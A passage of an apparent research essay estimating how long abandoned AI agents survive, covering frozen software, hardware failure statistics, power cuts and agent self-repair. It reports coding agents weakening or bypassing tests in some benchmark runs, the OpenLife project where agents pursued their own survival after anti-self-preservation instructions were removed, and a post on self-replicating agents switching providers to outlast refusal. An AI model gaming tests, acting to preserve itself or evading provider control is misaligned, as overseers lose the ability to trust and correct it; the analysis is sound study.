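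These studies all measure the chance of getting old software to run again, not the chance that running software will stop, so they apply to an abandoned agent only when something forces a fresh installation.

### Ways of freezing an agent

An author who wants an agent to last can freeze its software in several ways.

| Method | What it preserves | What can still break |
|---|---|---|
| Lock file | A list of the exact version of every library | Downloads, Python, the operating system, the driver |
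| Dockerfile | Instructions for building a container image | Anything the instructions download |
| Container image | The program and its libraries | The host computer's operating system, driver and GPU |
| Single-file program | The program, its libraries and sometimes the model | The operating system, driver and GPU |
| Virtual machine image | A complete operating system with everything installed | The host's virtualisation software and access to a GPU |

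The first two methods preserve instructions, and the other three preserve the software itself. A Docker image works without new downloads, unlike the Dockerfile that produces it, though people often confuse the two. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (2026) describes rebuilding images from their Dockerfiles and stresses how limited Dockerfiles are as a long-term record.

Containers can still get some old software running again. *Containing the Reproducibility Gap* (2026) lists four notebooks whose libraries had failed to install but did install in a new container. Two of the notebooks then ran, while one stopped at a missing module and the other at a permission error.

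Mozilla's llamafile project can pack llama.cpp and a model into a single-file program. The user downloads it once and starts it like any other program.

Virtual machines isolate an agent most thoroughly. *Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) explains that containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, while a virtual machine has its own, so an update to the host is less likely to affect the agent. However, the agent needs special access to use the host's GPU, and Nagashima's system runs local models on the main processor instead. The system also builds its virtual machines with current installers, so repeating the setup later won't produce an identical machine. Preserving one exactly requires saving its disk.

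### Security holes in frozen software

Frozen software keeps its security flaws, including those not yet discovered. The OSV vulnerability database entry *CVE-2025-52566* describes a flaw in how llama.cpp divides text into tokens. Text written to exploit the flaw could make the program write outside its allotted memory, which can crash a program or sometimes let an attacker take control of it. The developers fixed the flaw in build b5721, but an agent frozen with an earlier build still has it. The agent might encounter such text on a web page it reads every day.

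New warnings continue to appear for old versions. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131*, published in September 2026, describes a flaw in how build b5693 and earlier read GGUF files. The flaw is less dangerous to an abandoned agent, which loads the same trusted model file each time.

Security flaws don't reliably shorten an agent's life. An attacker might crash the agent, but might also keep it running for another purpose.

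### What an old model doesn't know

Freezing the model file also freezes the model's knowledge. Its parameters contain nothing about events after its training data ends, so it may answer a question about the present with something that used to be true. If 10% of the facts that an agent takes from its model change each year (a hypothetical rate), the share still correct after five years is

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

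Providers eventually retire hosted models, which limits how outdated they can become, but a self-hosted model has no such limit. Its wrong answers cause no errors in the log.

This matters much less if the agent gives the model the information it needs. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 could read the files in code repositories created after its training data ended, and it succeeded in 8 of 9 runs. Nine runs with a very strong model are limited evidence, but the planning agent's task is far easier. Its prompt contains the street's name and the current notices, so a model from 2026 should still be able to match them in 2036. It would be more likely to fail if the council renamed the street and the notices used only the new name.

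### One agent on three paths

Suppose someone set up a self-hosted planning agent in January 2025 on an Arch Linux computer with a GTX 1080, a Pascal card. The agent runs a small open-weight model with PyTorch 2.5.

If nobody touches the computer and it installs no updates, the new releases of 2025 and 2026 don't affect the agent. The agent can also survive a power cut if it restarts automatically without reinstalling anything.

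Now suppose the computer installs every system update and the scaffold upgrades PyTorch each time it starts. The system update of December 2025 brings driver 590, which doesn't load on a Pascal card. Even without that update, the agent would have lost the use of its GPU by PyTorch 2.12, whose standard download no longer supports Pascal. The scaffold then exits with an error every morning if a line of its code requires a GPU. If it can use the main processor instead, the neighbours still get their message, a few minutes later than usual.

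On the third path, the company replaces the computer with one that has an RTX 5090, and a technician who doesn't know about the agent copies the old disk to it. The old driver doesn't support the new card, so the technician installs a current one. The screen now works and the job looks finished, but the agent fails the next morning because PyTorch 2.5 contains no code for the card. If the agent had used a build of llama.cpp that included PTX, it would probably have started after a delay while the driver translated the code.

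## Hardware failure and power loss

A computer that nobody updates avoids broken libraries and mismatched drivers, but its parts still age. A power cut can also stop a working computer, which may stay off after the power returns.

### How each part fails

| Part | What goes wrong | What someone would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Hard drive | The motor, heads or magnetic surface wear out | Slow reads and errors, then a computer that won't start |
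| Solid-state drive | Memory cells wear out with writing, or the controller fails | The drive vanishes or stops accepting new data |
| Fan | The bearings wear out or dust clogs the blades | Noise, then heat, then a computer that slows down or shuts off |
| Power supply | Internal components degrade with heat and age | Sudden restarts, then no power at all |
| GPU | The chip, its memory or its connection fails | Driver errors, or a card that the computer no longer detects |
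| Backup battery | It loses capacity over several years | Nothing until the next power cut, when the computer goes off at once |
| Clock battery | It runs flat | A wrong date after a power cut |

Most of these failures stop the agent, but if a solid-state drive stops accepting new data, the agent can keep running and repeat work it has already done. If the planning agent can still read its list of reported notices but can't add to it, and the scaffold ignores the error, the neighbours may get the same notice every morning.

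### Hard drives

Backblaze, a cloud storage company, has published failure figures for its drives for more than 13 years. *Q2 2026 Drive Stats* (Doyle, 2026) reports 1,498 failures among 354,415 hard drives between April and June 2026, an annual rate of 1.73%. That quarter was unusually bad; the rate for all of 2025 was 1.36% across 344,196 drives (Backblaze, 2026).

A drive's failure rate depends heavily on its age. The next table groups the 31 drive models in Doyle's figures by average age and divides each group's failures by its total running time.

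| Average age of the model | Drives | Annual failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 years | 139,982 | 1.0% |
| 3 to 5 years | 90,951 | 1.5% |
| 5 to 7 years | 102,502 | 2.6% |
| Over 7 years | 20,980 | 3.4% |

The groups contain different models, so age isn't the only difference between them. Of the three oldest models, all made by Seagate, one failed at 2.5% a year and another at 9.3%. Tom's Hardware's *Peer-reviewed study of 443,000 Backblaze hard drives ranks HGST most reliable* reports that Seagate and Toshiba drives failed at roughly twice the rate of WD and HGST drives.

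A drive in a forgotten office computer may do worse than the drives behind these figures, which Backblaze's staff actively manage. Backblaze's (2026) first-quarter report describes a drive model with two mechanical faults, one of which appeared when the drives lost power and started again. Staff reduced the failures by switching those machines off and on less often. The company also tests drives before putting them into service, and its counting method misses any that fail on their first day.

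### Graphics processors

The best-known GPU figures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 405B model, which it described in 2024. The run used up to 16,384 H100 GPUs and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed 148 of them to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' main memory. As an annual rate, that is

(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 0.09

or about nine faults a year for every 100 GPUs. Counting all 419 interruptions, including software bugs and network faults, gives 17.

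Other data centres report from a few faults to about a hundred per 100 GPUs a year, largely because they count different things. At the high end, *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) found that jobs on 8 of Meta's GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days before failing, while jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for 7.9 hours. Both are about one failure per GPU per year. The causes ranged from users' own programs to broken hardware. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a hardware failure rate of 2% to 5% a month in IBM's AI clusters, which compounds to between 22% and 46% a year. Many of those failures needed repair by the manufacturer.

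Titan, an American supercomputer whose GPUs are now very old, is at the low end of the range of failure rates. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its GPUs over nearly seven years and counts 4,220 whose first failure was a memory error or a lost connection to the computer. If every card had run for all seven years, the rate would be about 3.5% a year, but some ran for less, so the true rate was higher. Cards at the top of a cabinet failed sooner than those at the bottom.

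Many of these faults don't destroy the card. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) identified ten GPU failures from driver error codes among 504 B200 GPUs in 55 days, or about 13 per 100 GPUs a year. The recommended response was to restart the program in two cases, reset the GPU in six and reboot the machine in two. Five of the ten were faults in the links between GPUs, which a machine with one GPU doesn't have.

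Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied Delta, an American university system with 1,168 GPUs, over 855 days. The GPUs' memory went more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the GPU hardware, partly because recent data-centre GPUs can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare one. Memory in newer cards may be less robust, since *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a per-GPU memory error rate 3.2 times as high for the H100 as for its predecessor, the A100.

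The weakest component on Delta was a small processor that handles some of the driver's work. More than 99% of its errors left the GPU unusable until someone rebooted the machine. On an abandoned computer, the next power cut might cause that reboot, which could bring a failed agent back.

### Heavy training and light use

A training run keeps thousands of linked GPUs close to full power day and night, so a brief fault in one card can stop the whole job and be counted in the failure statistics. If the planning agent used a local model for 20 seconds each morning, its GPU would run for about two hours a year. A momentary fault outside those 20 seconds would probably affect nothing.

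Figures from Puget Systems, an American company that builds workstations, are a better guide to a machine like that. In its review of 2025, the company reports failure rates of 0.25% to 0.45% for the three most reliable brands of GeForce card (NVIDIA's consumer GPUs), 0.47% for its main brand of power supply, and 0.74% for all the solid-state drives it has sold. These are shares of parts sold, not annual rates, and they include faults the company found before delivery. They also cover good brands and mostly new machines. A card that sits in a dusty cupboard for eight years could be much more likely to fail, even if it is almost always idle.

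### Warnings that nobody reads

Some failures can be predicted early enough for a person to prevent them. In *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used temperature, power and error readings from a ByteDance cluster to predict four kinds of GPU fault. Their system caught 80% of the overheating faults in its test, with a median warning of 23 hours, but only a third of the serious memory faults. Operators could use the time to inspect a card or move its work elsewhere, but on an abandoned machine nobody would act on the warning.

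Without monitoring, even a fixable fault can last a long time. On Delta, one memory error persisted for 17 days during a testing period because nothing alerted the staff to reset the GPU. Faults can also recur. *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) describes a machine that lost contact with a GPU three times in ten months, and warns that such machines are unlikely to recover permanently without intervention.

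### Restarting after a power cut

A power cut ends an abandoned agent only if something prevents the computer from resuming work. After the power returns, the following has to happen without anyone's help:

1. **The computer switches on.** A setting in its firmware decides whether it starts when power returns, and many PCs leave the factory set to stay off. A laptop can run on its battery for a few hours, but once that is empty it usually waits for someone to press the button.
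2. **The disk unlocks.** If the disk is encrypted, the computer may unlock it with a key stored in a security chip, or it may wait for a password.
3. **The agent starts.** A scheduled task or background service can start with the operating system. A program that its author launched by hand from a terminal window won't come back.
4. **The network returns.** The router may take several minutes to reconnect. An agent that starts only once, finds no connection and exits may stay down, while one that runs every morning gets another chance the next day.

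The number of power cuts matters more than their length. The average American electricity customer was without power for about 11 hours in 2024, mostly because of major events such as hurricanes, according to the US Energy Information Administration. American customers typically have between one and two interruptions a year. In Germany, the Federal Network Agency reported an average of 11.7 minutes without power in 2024. If a typical German power cut lasted an hour (a hypothetical figure), each customer would have about one every five years.

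For a computer that stays off after its first power cut, the number of cuts per year is the failure rate. At one a year, the chance of still running is

after one year: exp(−1) ≈ 37%

after three years: exp(−3) ≈ 5%

At one cut every five years, the figures are 82% and 55%. The real chances are lower, because official statistics usually leave out interruptions shorter than three to five minutes, and a cut of a few seconds can switch off a computer.

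A computer that normally restarts by itself lasts much longer. The rule for software updates applies here too, with u as the number of power cuts a year and p as the chance that a restart fails. With one cut a year and a hypothetical 5% chance of failure each time, the half-life is about 14 years.

### The work of owning a machine

Self-hosting a system such as Fergus's camera-trap program moves several duties from a central provider to the organisation that owns the computer. Fergus lists them in his November 2026 paper: supplying reliable power, keeping the machine switched on, updating software, making backups and maintaining security.

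The software automatically resumes running projects after a restart. If a camera's upload breaks off, the program waits five minutes and then processes what it has, so that one incomplete picture can't block the rest. Fergus tested interrupted uploads on a workstation, but he says he still has to measure stability over several weeks, including restarts and lost connections.

Field conditions can be harder on equipment than office conditions. During an earlier project in South Africa, elephants destroyed some of the cameras. One group in Kenya now uses the system's elephant alerts to open a valve on the water supply to a shared well. If the computer stopped and nobody noticed, the valve would no longer open when elephants came.

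### Who replaces the hardware

At home or in an office, nobody replaces a failed part unless someone notices and cares. Even then, the replacement may need newer drivers than the agent's software can use.

A rented virtual machine runs on a physical computer, called a host, which the cloud company owns and repairs or replaces. Google usually moves a virtual machine to another host before maintenance without stopping it. It can't do this for most machines with GPUs, so it shuts them down and, by default, starts them again afterwards. When Amazon withdraws a failing host, it emails the customer and stops the virtual machine on a set date. If the machine's disk is on Amazon's separate storage service, the customer can start it again on another host. If nobody does, an abandoned agent may stay stopped with its files intact while the disk charge continues. If the system disk was inside the old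 host, the files are lost.

On a managed platform, the customer supplies a program and a schedule, and the platform runs the program on whatever computer is free, so a broken disk or GPU rarely matters. But the platform's own rules can stop the agent. GitHub, for example, runs scheduled programs for its users and switches them off in a public repository after 60 days without activity. This is one of the few mechanisms that stop an agent because it has been neglected, though an agent that saves its memory file to the repository every morning keeps itself running by creating activity.

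### The chance that one machine survives a year

Suppose a self-hosted agent needs one hard drive, one power supply and one GPU, and that they fail independently. The chance that all three last a year is

S = (1 − drive rate) × (1 − power-supply rate) × (1 − GPU rate)

For a lightly used machine, Backblaze's rate for 2025 can stand for the drive, and Puget's figures of 0.47% and 0.45%, treated as annual rates, for the power supply and the GPU:

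0.9864 × 0.9953 × 0.9955 ≈ 97.7%

With the Llama 3 rate for the GPU instead, the result is

0.9864 × 0.9953 × 0.91 ≈ 89.3%

This second figure is pessimistic, since a restart would cure many of the faults that interrupted Meta's training.

A machine with a second drive that always holds a complete copy of the first can keep running if either one fails. An uninstalled spare would not help an abandoned agent, because nobody would be there to install it. The chance that both drives fail in the same year is 0.0136², or about 0.02%.

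| Machine | One year, one drive | One year, two drives | Ten years, one drive | Ten years, two drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly used GPU | 97.7% | 99.1% | 80% | 90% |
| GPU failing at the Llama 3 rate | 89.3% | 90.6% | 32% | 37% |

The second drive cuts the risk of losing the agent's data to about one seventieth of what it would be with one drive in the first year, but only to about one eighth over ten years, because nobody replaces the first drive that fails. Two drives from the same batch in the same case are also more likely to fail together than the calculation assumes.

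The ten-year figures are also too high because they assume a constant failure rate, while drives fail more often as they age. With the rates from the age table, a single drive has an 81% chance of lasting ten years instead of 87%.

The calculation also leaves out other parts, such as motherboards. Between 5% and 6% of Puget's motherboards failed. The company caught more than three quarters of those faults before delivery, but up to 1.5% of the motherboards may have failed in customers' hands. That would lower the first-year figure for the lightly used machine from 97.7% to about 96.3%.

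*The GRID and the Linux Farm at the RCF*, a 2003 account of 1,097 servers at an American physics laboratory, reports 0.0052 hardware failures per machine per month, mostly of disks and power supplies. That is about 6% a year, or a half-life of 11 years. The servers were busier than a forgotten office PC, and their parts are long obsolete. Still, judging by this rate, an estimate based on a few reliable components probably overstates the reliability of the whole machine.

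Power cuts can matter more than hardware failures. If the lightly used machine is in a place that averages one power cut a year, and it stays off after a cut, it has about a 36% chance of running through the first year, whether it has one drive or two.

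## Whether an agent can repair itself

An agent can't replace a dead disk or press a power button. But many of the other failures described so far can be fixed with a small edit, such as a new model name, a renamed field or a different web address. Coding agents make much larger changes every day, so an abandoned agent might be able to edit its own files to keep working after some of the models and services it was built on are gone.

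Agents can already work around some changes without editing anything. For example, a model can read a tool's new description and write a different call. Repair goes further by changing the agent's code or settings so that the fault doesn't recur.

### The steps of a repair

Suppose the neighbours' chat service renames a field in its requests from `text` to `message`. The model and the council's page still work, but the chat service rejects the planning agent's post with error 400. To recover without help, the agent has to notice the fault, find its cause, have permission to change its code, make the change, test it and restart.

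The planning agent fails at the first step. The model has already given its answer by the time the scaffold tries to post, and the chat service's error goes into a log that nobody reads, not back to the model. Scaffolds that let the model call tools itself usually return the error to the model, so a more general agent would get past this step. Returning errors doesn't help with silent degradation, which produces none.

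To find the cause, the model would need the error message, the scaffold's code and the chat service's current documentation. The planning agent's model receives only the day's notices and a question about them.

Permission is often the hardest step, because letting an agent rewrite its own code is risky. If the agent also reads web pages, anyone who controls one of those pages has a way to change what it does. Careful developers therefore give the agent no tool for editing files, or run it under an account that can read its program but not alter it. Many agents also run in containers, where an edit to the code is lost when the container is replaced with a fresh copy of the image.

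The change is easy to make because it is only one word, but testing it is harder. The planning agent has no practice chat group, so it can only test the change by messaging the real neighbours. A successful post also wouldn't show that the message was right. To check that, the agent would need an old copy of the council's page and the correct answer for that day.

Restarting is simple for the planning agent, which reloads its code every morning. An agent that runs continuously has to stop and restart itself, and if the new code contains a mistake, the program that could correct it is no longer running. Qu and colleagues therefore include monitoring and rollback when they describe how a self-sovereign agent would update itself. The agent would observe its results, propose a change, test it, install it, monitor the effects and restore the old version if things got worse. They add that this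 is still hard to do reliably, because an agent that changes its own memory, prompts or strategies can lose abilities.

A repair needs all six steps, so

chance of repair = the product of the chances of completing each step

If each step had a 90% chance of success (a hypothetical figure), the whole repair would have a 53% chance. If the agent has no permission to edit its files, the chance is zero, however good its model is.

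### Faults that disable the repairer

The renamed field leaves the model working, so the agent still has something to reason with. Other faults take that away:

| Fault | Can the agent still use its model? | What could repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The chat service changes its request format | Yes | The agent, if it can edit its code |
| The council moves its page | Yes | The agent, if it can search the web and edit its settings |
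| The provider retires the agent's only model | Not after the retirement date | The agent during the notice period, or a person afterwards |
| A library update stops the scaffold from starting | No | A separate program or a person |
| The chat service asks for a new login | Yes | A person |
| The model account runs out of money | No | A person, or automatic top-ups |
| The disk or power supply fails | No | A person |

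An agent can't repair itself after its only model is retired, even if the fix is a one-line change, because it needs a model to work out the fix. It has to act before the retirement, while the model still works and the log shows no errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, answered normally throughout the 61 days between Anthropic's announcement and the model's retirement.

An agent that sorts its absent operator's email might come across the provider's warning, but it would probably file or summarise it like any other message unless it had been instructed to look for news about its own model.

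### Shutdown dates that a program can read

OpenAI also publishes retirement dates in a form that doesn't depend on anyone reading email. A program can request the list of models from its API and look for a field called `shutdown_date` in each entry. The scaffold could do this every morning with a few lines of ordinary code:

days left = shutdown date − today's date

When the number fell below, say, 30, the scaffold could prompt the old model to help choose a new one. The field is optional, so its absence doesn't guarantee that the model will stay available.

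On 11 June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-5 mini on 11 December, and recommended `gpt-6.1-terra` as the replacement. A scaffold that ran such a check daily would have had about 180 chances to find the date and act on it.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a skill, or saved set of instructions, that can migrate a project to the recommended model. OpenAI also advises developers to send typical requests to both the old and new models and compare the answers, speed and cost before switching. An agent can make that comparison only before the shutdown date, because the old model won't answer requests afterwards.

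However, someone has to ask Codex for the migration, and someone has to write the morning check into the scaffold. An author who planned that far ahead could instead have given the agent fallback models. The date field is most useful to people who look after many agents, though it could also help a general-purpose agent whose instructions include keeping itself working. The planning agent's scaffold never requests the list.

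### How well coding agents repair other software

Researchers have tested the middle steps, finding the cause and making the change, much more thoroughly than the others. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) collected 203 library upgrades from real projects in which a bot had proposed the new version and a developer then had to change the project's own code to work with it. The coding agent got the old project, an instruction to make the upgrade and 60 minutes. It succeeded if its result passed hidden tests.

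The best combination of model and scaffold, GPT-5.5 in the program Copilot CLI, completed 100 of the 203 upgrades (49.3%). The same model completed only 70 in Claude Code, so the scaffold matters as well as the model. All ten combinations failed on the same 65 upgrades. The 203 upgrades are harder than average because Luo and colleagues looked for cases where changing the version number wasn't enough.

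One task, moving a project from version 3 to version 4 of OpenAI's library, was very close to the repair an abandoned agent might need. Version 4 changed how a program sets up its connection to the model and how it asks for an answer. Changing only the lines that load the library wasn't enough to pass.

Incomplete changes like that were the most common problem, appearing in 36.5% of the 1,262 failed runs. In 31.5% the new code ran but did the wrong thing, and in 28.6% the agent had misunderstood the cause. A run could have several problems. In 71 runs, or nearly 6%, the agent weakened or bypassed the tests. The hidden tests caught this, but an agent repairing itself might have only its own tests to rely on.

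Even genuine tests can miss a fault. Luo and colleagues cite an automated library upgrade at Spotify that passed the company's checks and then failed in use, as Spotify reported in September 2026.

They also wrote a short set of instructions telling agents to read the migration guide, update every affected file and test the result. With these instructions, the best combination completed 15% more upgrades, which would bring its completion rate to about 57%. An agent's author could give it similar instructions before leaving.

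*MigrationBench* (2025) tested a related task, moving a program to a newer version of its language. Agents had to convert 300 projects from Java 8 to Java 17. Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 71.7% of the projects, but on only 53.3% under a stricter standard that also required newer libraries. To count as a success, a project had to build and keep its existing tests, so agents couldn't pass by deleting tests.

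### Repairs on top of earlier repairs

An agent left alone for years would need repeated repairs, each starting from the code the last one left. Three benchmarks from 2026 test coding agents on long sequences of changes to the same software. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 stretches of real project history, averaging 233 days each. *SWE-Chain* (2026) covers 155 upgrades between consecutive releases of nine Python packages, and *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the histories of seven projects into 98 stages.

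| Benchmark | How the agent got each job | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-CI | A second agent studied failing tests and wrote up to five requirements at a time | Two Claude Opus models broke no working feature in more than half of the tasks |
| SWE-Chain | A written specification for each release | Claude Opus 4.7 passed 60.8% of the tests for new behaviour |
| SWE-Milestone | A stream of development tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.0%, a score that combines new features with avoiding damage |

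In all three studies, agents broke features that had worked. Most of the 20 models in SWE-CI completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without doing so. In SWE-Chain, Opus 4.7 broke about one working test for every four required tests it passed. Deng and colleagues report scores above 80% on isolated tasks, more than double the best score on continuous work. The agents kept adding features at a steady rate, but they didn't fix old faults as fast as new ones appeared.

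It isn't clear from those results whether the agents' earlier work made the later tasks harder or the later tasks were hard anyway. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by building 100 sequences of three changes and running every later change twice, once from the human developers' code and once from the agent's own. The agents' completion rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own code. The gap was 14.0 points when all the earlier tests also had to pass.

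The disadvantage came mostly from old mistakes, not untidy code. Two thirds of the projects that agents had already changed were failing an earlier test when the next task began. Only 1.9% of the tasks that started from a failing project ended with every test passing. In one sequence, an agent wrote code that split a file into lines incorrectly, then reused it in the next task. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all its tests and the next task wasn't already done.

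This is a bad sign for the planning agent, which has no tests. If its first repair were slightly wrong, the second would start from the flawed version. The outlook is better for an agent whose author left a good set of tests, as long as the agent runs them and doesn't alter them.

In all of these benchmarks, researchers prepared the computer, supplied a working model and told the agent to begin. SWE-CI comes closest to testing an agent that finds its own work, because one agent tells another what to do, but researchers still supplied the failing tests.

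### Small repairs and long tasks

None of the benchmark scores are for the newest models, and scores are rising. In SWE-CI, each provider's newer models always scored higher than its older ones, with the biggest gains among those released in 2026.

METR, which evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling about every 3.6 months. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions. The horizons themselves are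 less certain. If METR's estimates of human working time are consistently too high or too low, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

Even 12 hours is far more than most repairs to the planning agent would take. A programmer who knew what was wrong could rename the field in a minute, and the whole scaffold is probably shorter than a single file in some of the benchmark projects. An agent still using a model from March 2025 has a horizon of about an hour, which should be long enough for many repairs of this size. Automatic upgrades to newer models could make some abandoned agents better at repair as they get older.

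The low benchmark scores are compatible with the long horizons, because a model can still fail nearly half the time on tasks within its horizon. Luo and colleagues also gave each agent only one attempt and one hour. An abandoned agent could try again every day, although each attempt costs money and a bad one might leave the code worse.

The results are weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. After a repair, the planning agent can easily check whether the chat service accepts a message. It is harder for it to judge whether the council's new page still lists every planning notice, especially if nobody has asked it to.

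### Six agents trying to stay running

The most direct test of agents left to look after themselves is *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), a project in Japan that ran six agents for about twelve weeks, until mid-June 2026. The agents' only assigned task was to keep themselves going. They ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, and had long-term memory, internet access and a budget for model calls. An agent that spent its whole budget counted as dead.

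The starting budget was $600, and it ran out before any agent earned enough to continue. From 9 May the researchers paid an allowance of $15 a day to keep the agents running. The only income came from an agent called sami, which compiled its essays into a short book and sold one copy on day 85 for $5, equal to eight hours of the allowance.

People also did much of the maintenance. They created accounts, repaired failures and made changes that the agents asked for. Each agent had a background process that could write a missing tool or ask a person for something it couldn't build. A seventh agent, kei, changed code and settings under human supervision. Of the six steps, the agents often handled noticing a problem and proposing a solution, while people decided whether to allow it and checked the result.

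That help mattered early on, when the scaffold woke one agent every five minutes, even at night. Each waking cost a few cents, and most of the daily budget went on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval, and only later made it a setting that the agents could change.

Greater freedom also brought risk, which is why careful authors withhold permission. One agent, liv, received an access key in an unsolicited email and used it to run a command before checking who had sent it. This caused no serious harm, and the agents afterwards began recording how far they trusted each contact.

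Masumori and colleagues conclude that a model that solves assigned problems well is "markedly weaker" at finding and solving problems that affect its own survival. They suggest having one layer of the agent set concrete tasks and another carry them out.

OpenLife wasn't a controlled experiment, because the researchers kept changing the system while it ran. In late April they removed standard instructions that told the agents not to pursue self-preservation. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer models have since overtaken them. The agents also had to earn money, which is much harder than fixing a broken request. The planning agent doesn't need an income as long as its author's old employer keeps paying. Still, the OpenLife agents had far more freedom, memory and encouragement to maintain themselves than a typical abandoned agent, and they needed human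 help throughout.

### Who changes the model

*Personality Self-Replicators*, a post on the forum LessWrong from early 2026, is less reassuring. It is mainly about agents that spread by copying themselves, but part of its argument applies to any agent that outlives its model. An OpenClaw agent consists of a few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, and a scaffold that anyone can download, and it calls the model as a service. The post argues that one provider refusing to serve such agents would only partly work, because they "can be switched to use any model and provider".

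Likewise, the retirement of a model need not end an agent if another model can replace it. OpenLife supports the idea that models are replaceable, since its six agents ran on the same basic system with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and an open-weight model on local hardware. The post said that only the most sophisticated models could then run agents for long periods, but predicted that more, including open ones, would soon be able to. That would give an agent more replacements to choose from.

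The phrase "can be switched" could mean that either the agent or a person does the switching. In OpenLife, the researchers chose the models. In the post's example of an agent setting up a second copy, a person tells the agent to do so, and it uses her account. Changing models also requires a key for the new service, a way to pay for it, and requests that the new model accepts. A person has usually arranged all three.

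The two sources therefore disagree more about what agents do unasked than about what they can do. The post is right that no technical barrier ties most agents to one model, and today's coding agents could switch models in minutes if someone asked them to. OpenLife is better evidence about agents that nobody is instructing, though it didn't test this exact problem. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would mean giving agents access to their own settings, not telling them about their model's announced shutdown date, and counting how many were still working a week after it.

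For now, self-repair seems unlikely to save an agent like the planning agent, which can't see its own errors or edit its own files. A general-purpose agent that can do both, and has working access to a second model, has a reasonable chance of surviving changes to its tools and might survive its model's retirement.

### How much repair could add to an agent's life

If an agent can repair some faults but not others, its failure rate becomes

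r = r₁(1 − q) + r₂

where r₁ is the rate of faults it could repair, q is the chance that it repairs one successfully, and r₂ is the rate of faults that are beyond it, such as a dead disk or a lost login. Suppose that r₁ is 0.4 per year and r₂ is 0.1 (both hypothetical).

| Chance of a successful repair | Failure rate per year | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| 50% | 0.30 | 2.3 years |
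| 90% | 0.14 | 5.0 years |
| 100% | 0.10 | 6.9 years |

A 50% chance of successful repair, which is close to the best score on library upgrades, adds less than a year to the half-life. Higher chances add much more, but even perfect repair can't extend the half-life beyond 6.9 years, because the other faults remain. The formula also assumes that a successful repair leaves the agent as good as new, which the results on successive repairs make doubtful.

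This rate does not include model retirement. If a hosted agent's only model retires in eight months, the agent will stop then unless it switches to another model first, no matter how many smaller faults it has repaired.

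## Computers and programs that kept running for decades unattended

A computer can last a long time without repairing itself. Some have done the same job for decades on software that nobody updated, and some malicious programs still run years after their authors abandoned them, so some abandoned agents might survive too.

### Five old machines

| Machine | Time in service | What it depended on | Who intervened | What ended it |
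|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetWare file server at a financial company | 16.5 years without a restart | Power with battery backup, its disks, the office network | Staff who monitored it | Staff switched it off when its disks began to fail |
| FreeBSD server that tracked customers' usage | 18 years and 10 months | Power, one disk, a network | Its operator | The operator retired it when its disk began to fail |
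| Stratus server at a steel-coating plant | About 24 years | Power, duplicate components, spare parts | An engineer who replaced parts | A planned upgrade |
| Amiga that ran school heating | Almost 30 years by 2016 | Power, a disk, a modem and radio link | School staff, someone who replaced the disk, the original programmer | Still running in spring 2016 |
| AMSAT-OSCAR 7 satellite | 50 years in orbit, about 29 of them working | Sunlight and its solar panels | Volunteers who sent it commands | Still working in August 2024 |

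These machines still got some maintenance. Phil Hogan started the Stratus server in 1993 and was still looking after it 24 years later, according to Computerworld. He had replaced disk drives, power supplies and other parts, and estimated that nearly 80% of the machine was original. It had duplicates of its main components, so one could fail without stopping the system. Its operating system hadn't had an update since the early 2000s. Hogan's company considered replacing the hardware around 2000 but "just didn't get around to it", he said in Stratus Technologies' *Stratus4Uptime Contest Winner's Server Is 17 Years Running... and Still Counting* (2010). Changes of ownership interrupted later plans to upgrade it.

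An Amiga, a personal computer from the 1980s, switched boilers, fans and pumps on and off in 19 schools in Grand Rapids, Michigan. It reached them by modem and radio, according to Engadget's *An '80s-era Amiga controls the heating for an entire school district* (2015). It had needed only two new monitors and a mouse, according to eTeknix's *1980s Commodore Amiga Still Working Day & Night at School*. But when Lasser requested the district's maintenance records, he received a February 2013 invoice for replacing the hard drive (*Grand Rapids Amiga*, 2016). The district had no other records, so there may have been more repairs. The programmer, who had written the software as a high school student, still lived nearby and could help if something went wrong (Ubergizmo, 2015).

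The NetWare machine stored files and handled printing for up to 100 people, and DevX's *If Only the Cloud Had Netware’s Uptime* says it was still doing the same work after 16 years. A central battery system protected it from power cuts, according to TekRevue's *NetWare File Server Runs Continuously For More Than 16 Years*. The FreeBSD machine, described in Megalextoria's *Server retired after 18 years and ten months* (2016), collected records of customers' connections and warned about excessive use. Both stories come from the operators' accounts, which other websites repeated.

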